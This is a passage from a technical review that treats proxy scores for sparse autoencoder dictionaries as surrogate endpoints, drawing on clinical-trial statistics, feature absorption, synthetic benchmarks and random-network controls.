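In the first formula, $\sigma_{SS}$ and $\sigma_{TT}$ are the variances of the patients' leftover terms and $\sigma_{ST}$ is their covariance. In the second, $d_{aa}$ and $d_{bb}$ are the variances of the true treatment effects across trials and $d_{ab}$ is their covariance. A fuller version also uses the marker's average level in the control group as a predictor. The individual-level figure for the ovarian cancer trials is 0.944 squared, or 0.89. Burzykowski, who helped develop the method, calls a surrogate "valid at the trial-level" when the second R-squared is close to 1.

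The trial-level figure takes care to estimate because the same patients supply both effects in a trial. If healthier patients happen to land in the treatment group, the treatment will seem to improve both the marker and the outcome. With small trials, these chance imbalances alone can make the two effects correlate across trials, and the model needs many trials to separate them from real differences between treatments. Four trials of ovarian cancer were too few, so Buyse and colleagues split the two largest by treatment centre and obtained 50 units, the smallest of which had two patients. They also argue that a relationship that holds across different patients and treatment regimens deserves more trust than one found in uniform trials.

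The two associations can differ greatly. In breast cancer, patients whose tumour has disappeared by the time of surgery live longer on average. Pertuzumab raised the share of patients with this response from 29 to 46 percent, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval. In a later trial of the drug given after surgery, 94.1 percent of patients on pertuzumab were alive and free of invasive disease after three years, compared with 93.2 percent of those not taking it. In *Bedside implications of the use of surrogate endpoints*, Olivier, Haslam and colleagues (2024) use this case to distinguish a prognostic marker from a surrogate. They concede that most patients in the later trial did well anyway, which left no room for a gain of 17 percentage points.

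### The surrogate threshold effect and the German rule

A correlation describes how good a surrogate is in general, but a doctor with results from a new trial wants to know whether the effect on the surrogate is large enough to rely on. That threshold, called the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the line fitted to past trials predicts an effect on the outcome that is reliably above zero.

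Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month a drug delays tumour growth predicts half a month of extra survival, and that the prediction for a new trial can be off by two months in either direction. A three-month delay then predicts a gain of 1.5 months, but the range of possible effects runs from a loss of 0.5 months to a gain of 3.5. With a four-month delay the range starts at zero, so four months is the threshold for predicting a benefit. If the effects on tumour growth and survival are only weakly related across trials, the range is wider and the threshold is higher, perhaps higher than any drug can reach.

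Both tools appear in the rules of IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposes to treat a surrogate as valid if the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome is at least 0.85, invalid if it is 0.7 or less, and of unclear validity in between. The correlation is $R$, not R-squared, so at 0.85 the surrogate accounts for only about 72 percent of the variation between trials in the treatment's effect on the outcome.

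IQWiG applies the upper limit to the lower end of the confidence interval, so the observed correlation must be higher than the limit to pass. By a standard approximation that ignores the error within each trial, it would have to reach about 0.96 with ten trials or 0.91 with fifty.

The validation study must also be highly reliable to prove anything. If it is, but the correlation falls in the unclear range, a drug can still pass by meeting the threshold effect. IQWiG considers a benefit proven if the 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's effect on the surrogate lies wholly above the threshold, and accepts a weaker "indication" of benefit if only the 80 percent interval does.

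IQWiG uses a threshold of 0.85 but acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted and that various authors suggest 0.9. It also warns that a surrogate validated for one disease or treatment may not be valid for another. None of the 21 publications it reviewed on colon and breast cancer consistently met recognised quality standards. The best candidate surrogate was the time until early colon cancer returns. It correlated highly with survival in both relevant studies, but IQWiG found no proof that it was valid because the studies were unreliable.

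Some researchers consider the rule too demanding. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated trials with a surrogate that was good by construction. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and a drug that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30 percent, the threshold method proved the surrogate valid only about 40 percent of the time. The correlation method did worse in every scenario. Both authors work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which has an interest in easier rules, but their result agrees with the arithmetic above. When only a few trials are available, failing to validate a surrogate is weak evidence that it is bad.

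### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a marker that is associated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can arise under ordinary conditions, as an invented example shows.

Say that everyone has a 5 percent risk of death, and that people with a certain marker have an extra 3 points. Without treatment, 80 percent of patients have the marker. A drug cuts that to 20 percent, but it adds 5 points of risk of its own to everyone who takes it. The expected results for 1,000 patients in each group are:

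| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 64 (8%) | 26 (13%) |
| Patients without the marker | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| All deaths | 74 (7.4%) | 106 (10.6%) |

The marker causes deaths here, and removing it saves lives. If the drug did nothing else, mortality would fall from 7.4 to 5.6 percent. The drug therefore does net harm if its other effects raise mortality by more than 1.8 percentage points.

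Among patients on the drug, 10 percent of those without the marker die, compared with 13 percent of those with it, so the drug can seem to work in patients who respond to it, as in CAST. The same 3-point gap appears in the placebo group. Better data on individual patients would confirm the gap but not reveal the drug's harm, which shows up only in a comparison of total deaths between the groups. When the two groups are pooled, 90 of 1,000 patients with the marker die and so do 90 of 1,000 without it, so the marker seems to have no connection with death. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore adjust the individual-level association for treatment.

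VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, shows that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions:

- The treatment has a direct effect on the outcome that works against its effect through the marker, as in the example.
- Something else influences both the marker and the outcome. Randomization does not remove this problem, because investigators randomize the treatment and not the marker.
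- The treatment improves the marker in different people from those whom the marker affects. A drug might remove a marker from 40 patients in whom it is harmless and cause it in 10 in whom it is deadly. The marker becomes rarer and deaths increase.

An investigator who can exclude all three can rule out the paradox. This is seldom possible from data alone, because there may be a direct effect that nobody has thought of. Knowing a drug's mechanism can help, but doctors may overestimate how well they understand it, as those who prescribed encainide did.

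The paradox has occurred in cancer treatment as well as in cardiology. McIntyre (2024), in *Surrogate endpoints*, cites the BELLINI trial, in which venetoclax delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but increased the risk of death. The drug is still approved for a form of leukaemia, where its benefits outweigh its harms.

A high trial-level correlation does not by itself rule out the paradox. Suppose investigators tested ten drugs like the one in the table, each removing the marker from a different share of patients but adding the same 5 points of risk. The drugs that removed it from the most patients would have the lowest mortality, and the correlation across trials would be perfect. Yet every drug would be worse than placebo, and even one that eliminated the marker in all patients would raise the risk of death by 2.6 points. The threshold effect reveals the problem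 because it depends on where the line lies as well as on how closely the points follow it.

### The same terms for dictionaries

The comparison between training changes and treatments extends to patients, trials and the two kinds of association.

| Clinical trials | Sparse dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to training, such as a new design or sparsity penalty |
| Marker | A proxy score |
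| Clinical outcome | Success at a downstream task |
| Patient | A latent |
| One trial | Dictionaries trained with and without the change, and otherwise alike |
| Individual-level association | Whether higher-scoring latents in one dictionary are more useful |
| Trial-level association | Whether changes that raise the score more also raise usefulness more |

Of the four proxy scores, only the automated interpretability score naturally applies to a single latent. Researchers can ask, for instance, whether the latents with the most accurate descriptions are also the best for steering. L0, explained variance and loss recovered describe a whole dictionary, so the individual-level question hardly arises for them.

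Correlations between score and usefulness across trained dictionaries can mislead when the dictionaries differ in size, sparsity and design, because any of these could influence both. The evidence is most like a set of trials when each comparison changes one thing about the training and keeps the language model, layer and data the same.

The association researchers need depends on what they are deciding. If the individual-level association is strong, someone who wants a few latents to steer with can reasonably choose them by score from a finished dictionary. Deciding whether to train a TopK or a Matryoshka dictionary is a choice between treatments, and only a trial-level association justifies making it by score. Researchers can rank several new designs against each other if usefulness rises with the score. To conclude that a new design beats the old one, they also need to know that the change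 does no fixed harm of its own, like the 5 points of risk that all ten drugs shared.

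## How a dictionary's scores can improve while the dictionary gets worse

Changes to a dictionary's training can do harm that the proxy scores do not measure. A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the dictionary's usefulness, and in most cases a short calculation shows how.

### Sparsity and feature absorption

Some concepts imply others, as "pig" implies "animal". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model has a direction for "animal" that is active on 10 percent of tokens and one for "pig" that is active on 2 percent. The "animal" direction is always active when the "pig" direction is. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction. Both latents are active on tokens about pigs, so together they add 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 to L0.

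In another dictionary, the pig latent's direction is the sum of the two directions, and the animal latent stays off whenever the token is about pigs. The pig latent alone reconstructs those tokens, so the reconstruction is identical. The animal latent is active on only 8 percent of tokens, and the pair adds 0.10 to L0 instead of 0.12. This dictionary scores better, but its animal latent is inactive on a fifth of the tokens about animals.

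Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that the standard training loss favours it. They let a number $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average sum of the two latents' values is

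$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

For the pigs this is $0.02(2 - \delta) + 0.08$, which falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10. Gradient descent can therefore move from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. The proof assumes that the pig latent's direction can grow longer. If training fixes its length, the latent must take a larger value instead, and the sum still falls, but only to about 0.108.

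The same thing happens in real models. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to mark tokens starting with S but stayed off for "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

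Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent takes over. Absorption matters most to someone who relies on one latent to catch every instance of something, such as deceptive behaviour, because the instances that latent misses look arbitrary and are hard to anticipate.

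Fleming and DeMets described several ways a surrogate endpoint can fail, and absorption most resembles the one in which a drug has a harmful side effect that the marker does not reflect. The comparison is loose because a side effect is often separate from the drug's intended action, so chemists can look for a safer drug that does the same job. But in the pig example, the gap in the animal latent is itself what lowers L0.

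### Splitting, merging and the one-latent limit

As dictionaries grow, a general latent often splits into several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. They do not consider this a serious problem because both latents are easy to find.

Merging is more troublesome. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. L0 falls by half and the reconstruction is just as good, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for "blue", and anyone who wants to detect blue has to find and combine three latents.

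Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second dictionary on the directions of a first one, which had 49,152 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked to pick that latent out of five, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the pieces explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones miss, so making a dictionary larger does add information.

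Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation and use exactly one per token. Its L0 would be 1, and its explained variance and loss recovered would both be perfect, but it would explain nothing because it would just be a list of activations. Sparsity here resembles a marker that lies off the causal path, since a dictionary can be sparse without separating any concepts. That comparison fails for ordinary dictionaries, in which the limit on active latents pushes training toward meaningful directions.

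### Reconstruction error

Squared error gives most weight to concepts that are frequent and strongly active. If the directions are at right angles, leaving out a concept adds roughly its frequency times the square of its strength to the error. Leaving out a concept that is active on 10 percent of tokens with strength 4 therefore adds about 1.6, while leaving out one that is active on 0.1 percent with strength 2 adds about 0.004. A dictionary that omits both would reduce its error about four times as much by removing 1 percent of the common concept's error as by learning the rare concept perfectly. Yet the rare concept may be the only one that matters to someone trying to remove a narrow body of knowledge from a model.

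Leask and colleagues give a real example from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary with 768 latents had no similar latent. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29 where that latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger one. An average over all text hides most of this difference because the phrase is rare.

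This is similar to the case where a treatment blocks only one of several paths, so the benefit is real but smaller than one would expect from the marker. But reconstruction error partly measures what researchers want, a faithful copy, while a marker such as cholesterol is only a cause of the outcome.

Comparing dictionaries at the same L0 creates a different problem, because a dictionary with the wrong directions can have the lower error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and built a dictionary with exactly the right directions. When they allowed only five active latents per token, its squared error was 4.88. A dictionary trained under the same limit had an error of 2.73, although its directions were wrong.

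The trained dictionary did better by mixing features that tend to occur together. When there are too few latents to represent every feature present, each latent reduces the error more if it also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. Latents also acquire negative components of features that rarely occur with their own. If French poetry and Harry Potter rarely appear together, for example, the latent for French poetry acquires a negative component of Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features, gradient descent will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

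When L0 is set too low, the usual comparison of reconstruction errors at the same L0 would therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that found the true features. Similarly, a trial that measures only a marker misses the benefit of a treatment that works along a path bypassing the marker. The problem is more serious for dictionaries, because the better dictionary gets a worse score.

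Nobody knows how many features are truly active in a real language model, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect it is common. In their experiments on two small models, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, while many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. They also suggest checking how similar a dictionary's directions are to one another, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. They trust this check more for spotting an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best value.

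### Loss recovered

Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 nats, the usual unit for cross-entropy. Deleting the activation raises the loss to 12.5, and using the dictionary's copy brings it down to 2.7. The loss recovered is 9.8 out of 10, or 98 percent. But the remaining 0.2 nats is a lot for a language model, equivalent to the model choosing the next token from 14.9 equally likely options instead of 12.2.

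The score also depends on how much deletion raises the loss. If deletion had raised the loss only to 7.5, the same dictionary would have scored 96 percent. Leask and colleagues report that their smallest GPT-2 dictionary scored 91.5 percent against a baseline that replaces the activation with zeros and 87.6 percent against one that replaces it with the average activation. Scores from different models, layers or baselines are therefore not comparable.

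Because loss recovered is an average over tokens, it can also hide severe damage to a rare ability. If the dictionary is perfect except on the 1 percent of tokens about chemistry, where it adds 3 nats of loss, the average loss rises by 0.03 nats and the score is 99.7 percent. The dictionary is still useless for studying the model's ability in chemistry.

The inflated percentage doesn't fit any of the routes, because the problem is the scale and not the causal path. Similarly, a change in a medical marker can be statistically significant but too small to help anyone.

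### What the automated interpretability score leaves out

SAEBench's score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also uses, measures only how often the judge sorts passages correctly. It does not depend on how the latent affects the model's output, which is what matters for steering. The description "the word *short*" would predict almost perfectly when the "short" latent is active, but steering with that latent would also add "starts with S". *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this by separately scoring two descriptions of each latent, one of what activates it and one of the words it makes more likely.

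An accurate description of a latent's inputs may not be on the causal path to successful steering. The parallel with surrogate failures in medicine is only partial, because a latent's inputs and its effects are often related.

Absorption also barely affects the score. Suppose a latent described as "animals" is not active on pigs, and 2 percent of passages mention pigs and no other animal. In a test of 14 passages, ten of them random, the judge will wrongly expect the latent to be active in 0.2 of the random passages on average, which lowers the score by 1.4 percentage points. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and reports that it did not significantly change the interpretability score. That test used only 128 latents per dictionary, so it could have missed a small change.

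Latents tied to a single word have an advantage because the judge only needs to look for that word. A latent for sarcasm might be more useful, but its description and the judge's predictions are both more likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues found some support for this using a method that needs less compute and describes latents as short word patterns. The patterns fit best in dictionaries with many latents but few active at once. Raising L0 made the patterns fit worse but, up to a point, made the latents better at tracking known concepts such as sentiment. Their method can only express word patterns, though, so it probably exaggerates the advantage that single-word latents have with a judge that reads English descriptions.

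### How the choice of test passages affects the score

Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier OpenAI work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" was much too broad, but it scored highly because most test passages were either strong activations, which it covered, or random text, which seldom contained "stop". The problem is worse for latents that activate less often. If a latent is active in one passage in 1,000 and its description covers two in 1,000, a test with ten random passages will expose the mistake about 1% of the time.

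In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used this to test the scoring methods themselves. They took the correct concept for a unit of a network, doubled the number of inputs it covered by adding random ones, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. The correlation between predicted and actual activity fell for 99.9 percent of units when the test inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60 percent when half the inputs came from the strongest activations. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to active and inactive cases, fell for 54 percent. The units tested were mostly ordinary neurons and probes, but the methods failed mainly on rarely active units, and dictionary latents are designed to be rarely active.

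The score is also unreliable from one measurement to the next. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. In both language models tested, these choices together affected scores more than the dictionary's design did. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the design for less than 7 percent.

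Detection, the method closest to SAEBench's, was the most stable. But when only the sampled examples changed, lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18 percent of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7 percent in the other. Averages over many latents were steadier. In the smaller model, the mean detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the score is consistent, not whether it measures interpretability. Their result matters for anyone who chooses individual latents by score, because the top ten in one draw may have little in common with the top ten in the next. It also complicates studies of whether the score predicts usefulness, because random error weakens correlations. A weak correlation could mean that the score is noisy rather than that interpretability is unimportant.

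A judge can also get a high score without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. In Neuronpedia's passages, the most strongly activating word was usually in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without reading the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges.

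Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When the marks in inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, no longer clearly above the judges'. There is also little sign that the judges used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so this particular shortcut is impossible there.

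A low score can also reflect a poor description of a clear latent, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the possibility that a high score may reflect simple statistics of the text instead of anything the model learned. Apart from the shortcut, these problems are mostly faults of measurement, like a blood pressure cuff that gives a different reading each time, and the causal routes do not cover them.

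### The case for the scores

Defenders of the scores can accept all of this and still argue that a useful dictionary needs reasonable values on each of them. Karvonen and colleagues take this view of sparsity and reconstruction, calling the trade-off between them "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating a dictionary. They agree that small gains on these measures need not make a dictionary more useful. But they say researchers adopted the measures because training for accurate reconstruction at a given sparsity produces latents people can interpret.

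Very bad scores are informative. A dictionary with an explained variance near zero has captured almost nothing of the model's activity. If nearly every latent is active on every token, people are unlikely to be able to interpret the latents one by one. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers. At an L0 of 512, their dictionaries got worse at tracking known concepts, and each latent's effects on the output became less narrow. If descriptions of latents predict their activity no better than chance, nobody can use those descriptions to choose a latent.

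The strength of this defence depends on how the dictionary is used. Unlearning that passes a model's activity through the dictionary needs good reconstruction, because any error can damage the abilities that unlearning is supposed to preserve. Steering with a single latent needs only that latent to be good, and a dictionary that reconstructs poorly overall may still contain it. The artificial example of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limits the defence further. The correct dictionary had the worse error when L0 was too low, so a high error can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong L0.

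## Tests with a known answer: synthetic data, board games and random controls

Researchers cannot check directly whether a high-scoring dictionary has found the features a language model uses, but they can build artificial activations from directions they chose and count how many of those directions a dictionary recovers. They can also prevent a model or a dictionary from learning and see whether the scores fall.

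### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They then made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i \, c_i \, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a direction, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b_i$ is 1 when the direction is active and 0 otherwise. In one setting, every direction was active in 0.625 percent of the samples. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 6 percent to about three in a million. The second setting is closer to real models, where a few features are common and most are rare.

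The researchers trained four types of dictionary on these activations. Each had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, exactly the right size and sparsity. For each true direction, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles.

With constant frequencies, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine of at least 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. With varying frequencies, all four dictionaries explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

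The result with varying frequencies is direct evidence against using explained variance to choose between designs, because TopK recovered about five times as many true directions as the other dictionaries at the same L0 and almost the same explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to settle on a different solution. They suspect the advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, because TopK did not stand out when they compared dictionaries for a real language model with random controls.

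The artificial task is also very hard. An activation with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions overlaps by chance with the inactive directions. By a rough calculation, the typical chance overlap is about half as strong as an active direction, and dozens of the nearly 3,200 inactive directions will look just as active as the 20 that are. An encoder that computes all its latents in one step therefore cannot reliably tell which directions are active, even if it has learned every direction correctly.

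Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 directions because real dictionaries often have 32 or more latents per dimension, whereas earlier artificial tests had about two. But accidental overlap depends mostly on how many directions are active at once. Their artificial data had one active direction for every five dimensions, compared with about one active latent for every 14 dimensions in their dictionaries for a real model. Some of the failure may come from this crowding in the artificial data.

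### A larger synthetic benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. They designed some features to occur together often and arranged 10,880 features in trees, where a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. This condition leads to absorption. They gave their dictionaries only 4,096 latents because they expect every dictionary for a real language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

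They compared five designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs each. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

Since the true features were known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could measure how closely the latents' directions matched them. They also used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected its feature. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. A perfect detector scores 1.

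Choosing between Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka by reconstruction would have led to the wrong design. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance of the five designs but did poorly on both measures of the true features. Matryoshka did best on both measures, with an F1 that peaked at about 0.88, even though its explained variance was poor.

To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, and the extra overlap made reconstruction worse for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its match to the true features got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that its more flexible selection of latents lets it use accidental overlaps to rebuild the activation without learning the features. If recovery of the true features is the outcome, this result comes close to the surrogate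 paradox, because a change to the training raises the score and makes the dictionary worse.

Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. They raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, probably because the dictionaries mixed features that tend to occur together. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on the true features and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction when the researchers changed the frequencies, the correlations and the depth of the trees. But ReLU dictionaries matched the true directions best when the features varied greatly in strength.

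Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same synthetic data and obtained these results, where similarity is the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

| Design | Explained variance (L0 of 20) | Similarity (L0 of 20) | Explained variance (L0 of 100) | Similarity (L0 of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
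| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

They take this as confirmation of their first experiment, since three of the four designs combine high explained variance with low similarity. But the same numbers also show that explained variance ranks the designs well. At an L0 of 20, it puts all four in the right order. At an L0 of 100, it misorders only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied on both measures.

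Matryoshka comes last here but came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two teams trained their dictionaries differently and used different similarity measures, and either difference could explain the reversal. On synthetic data, then, reconstruction has a mixed record of ranking designs correctly. It failed badly for Matching Pursuit and for TopK with varying frequencies, but worked well in the rerun.

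A simpler method, training a classifier on labelled examples of each feature, detected features better than even the best dictionary, Matryoshka. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with Matryoshka's 0.88. This result is relevant only to the claim that dictionaries lose to simpler methods.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are straight directions, so a design that fails on data built that way is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is persuasive if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every way that matters, but nobody can verify that they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know realistic values for the number of features, their overlap or their correlations, and that real networks may contain structure nobody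 has thought to imitate. Others have still found the benchmark useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, is an audit that trained 35 dictionaries on it and added random controls and a perfect dictionary for comparison.

### Chess and Othello

Board games offer known answers inside a real trained network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that simple classifiers could read the position of the pieces from the models' activations, so the models must represent the board.

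Board games give a long list of features that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on F3". In chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 of these features. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game and measured their coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage finds the latent that best detects each feature and averages these latents' F1 scores. Board reconstruction measures how much of the position one can work out using only latents that are right about some square at least 95 percent of the time.

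The best results for each method were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Dictionaries for the trained models contained a lot of information about the board, while dictionaries for models with random weights contained very little. The large gap between coverage and board reconstruction suggests that the information was often spread over several latents. A latent that is active only for a knight on F3 in one common opening reliably indicates a knight on F3, but it is inactive for most knights on that square.

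L0 and loss recovered were fairly good proxies for dictionary quality in these experiments. The dictionaries with the best coverage and board reconstruction were in the bend of the trade-off curve, where a small number of active latents already recovers most of the loss. But dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, even though the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

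The researchers drew up the list of board features themselves, so a dictionary gets no credit for representing the game in other terms. They also did not test whether dictionaries with better coverage were more useful for anything.

### Models that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard methods of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because they had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for the number of tests.

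Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases in which interpretability methods produce plausible results for neural networks with random weights. In a case they add themselves, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a random network predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. They propose applying each method to a randomized copy of the network and checking that the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. They call even this "a very low bar", because a method can pass it and still give just one of many explanations that fit the data equally well.

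Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As another control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its tokens, with fresh noise each time a token appeared.

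In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Loss recovered cannot be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without a dictionary.

Most latents in the random models were active on a single word or a handful of words. For example, one from a random version of the largest model was active on "small". The trained models also had latents that were active on many different words and still fit their descriptions, and latents in their later layers were less tied to single words. This difference showed up in a simple measure of how widely a latent's activity is spread over words, but not in the average interpretability score.

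A little algebra suggests how a random network can produce clear latents. Any particular word is rare, so the input to a language model is already sparse. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is the same sparse combination, with directions $WD$ instead of $D$. A dictionary can recover it even though $W$ is untrained. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes strengthen it.

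In such cases, a latent that is active on "small" has an accurate description, and the random model's activations do contain that information, so the interpretability score is not exactly wrong. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as evidence of something the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries for trained models find only what dictionaries for random models find.

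The result from Heap and colleagues doesn't hold everywhere. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the board game dictionaries did far worse on random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, do not correspond to rare tokens. A dictionary that only recovers the input scores low on a board game test.

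The replies seem to have been informal. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to how the descriptions were produced and scored. The comment is a second-hand account of Twitter posts, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the objection is consistent with other researchers' findings that the score depends strongly on the choice of passages.

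Random controls show that a high score does not prove a dictionary has learned features, but not how well the score ranks dictionaries properly trained on real models. In an invented example, random controls score 0.70 and trained dictionaries score between 0.72 and 0.80. A score of 0.72 would be weak evidence that a dictionary had learned anything, but the scores might still rank the trained dictionaries correctly. Conversely, a score could perfectly separate random dictionaries from trained ones without helping researchers choose between two good designs.

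### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized the dictionary instead. They trained three restricted versions of each design:

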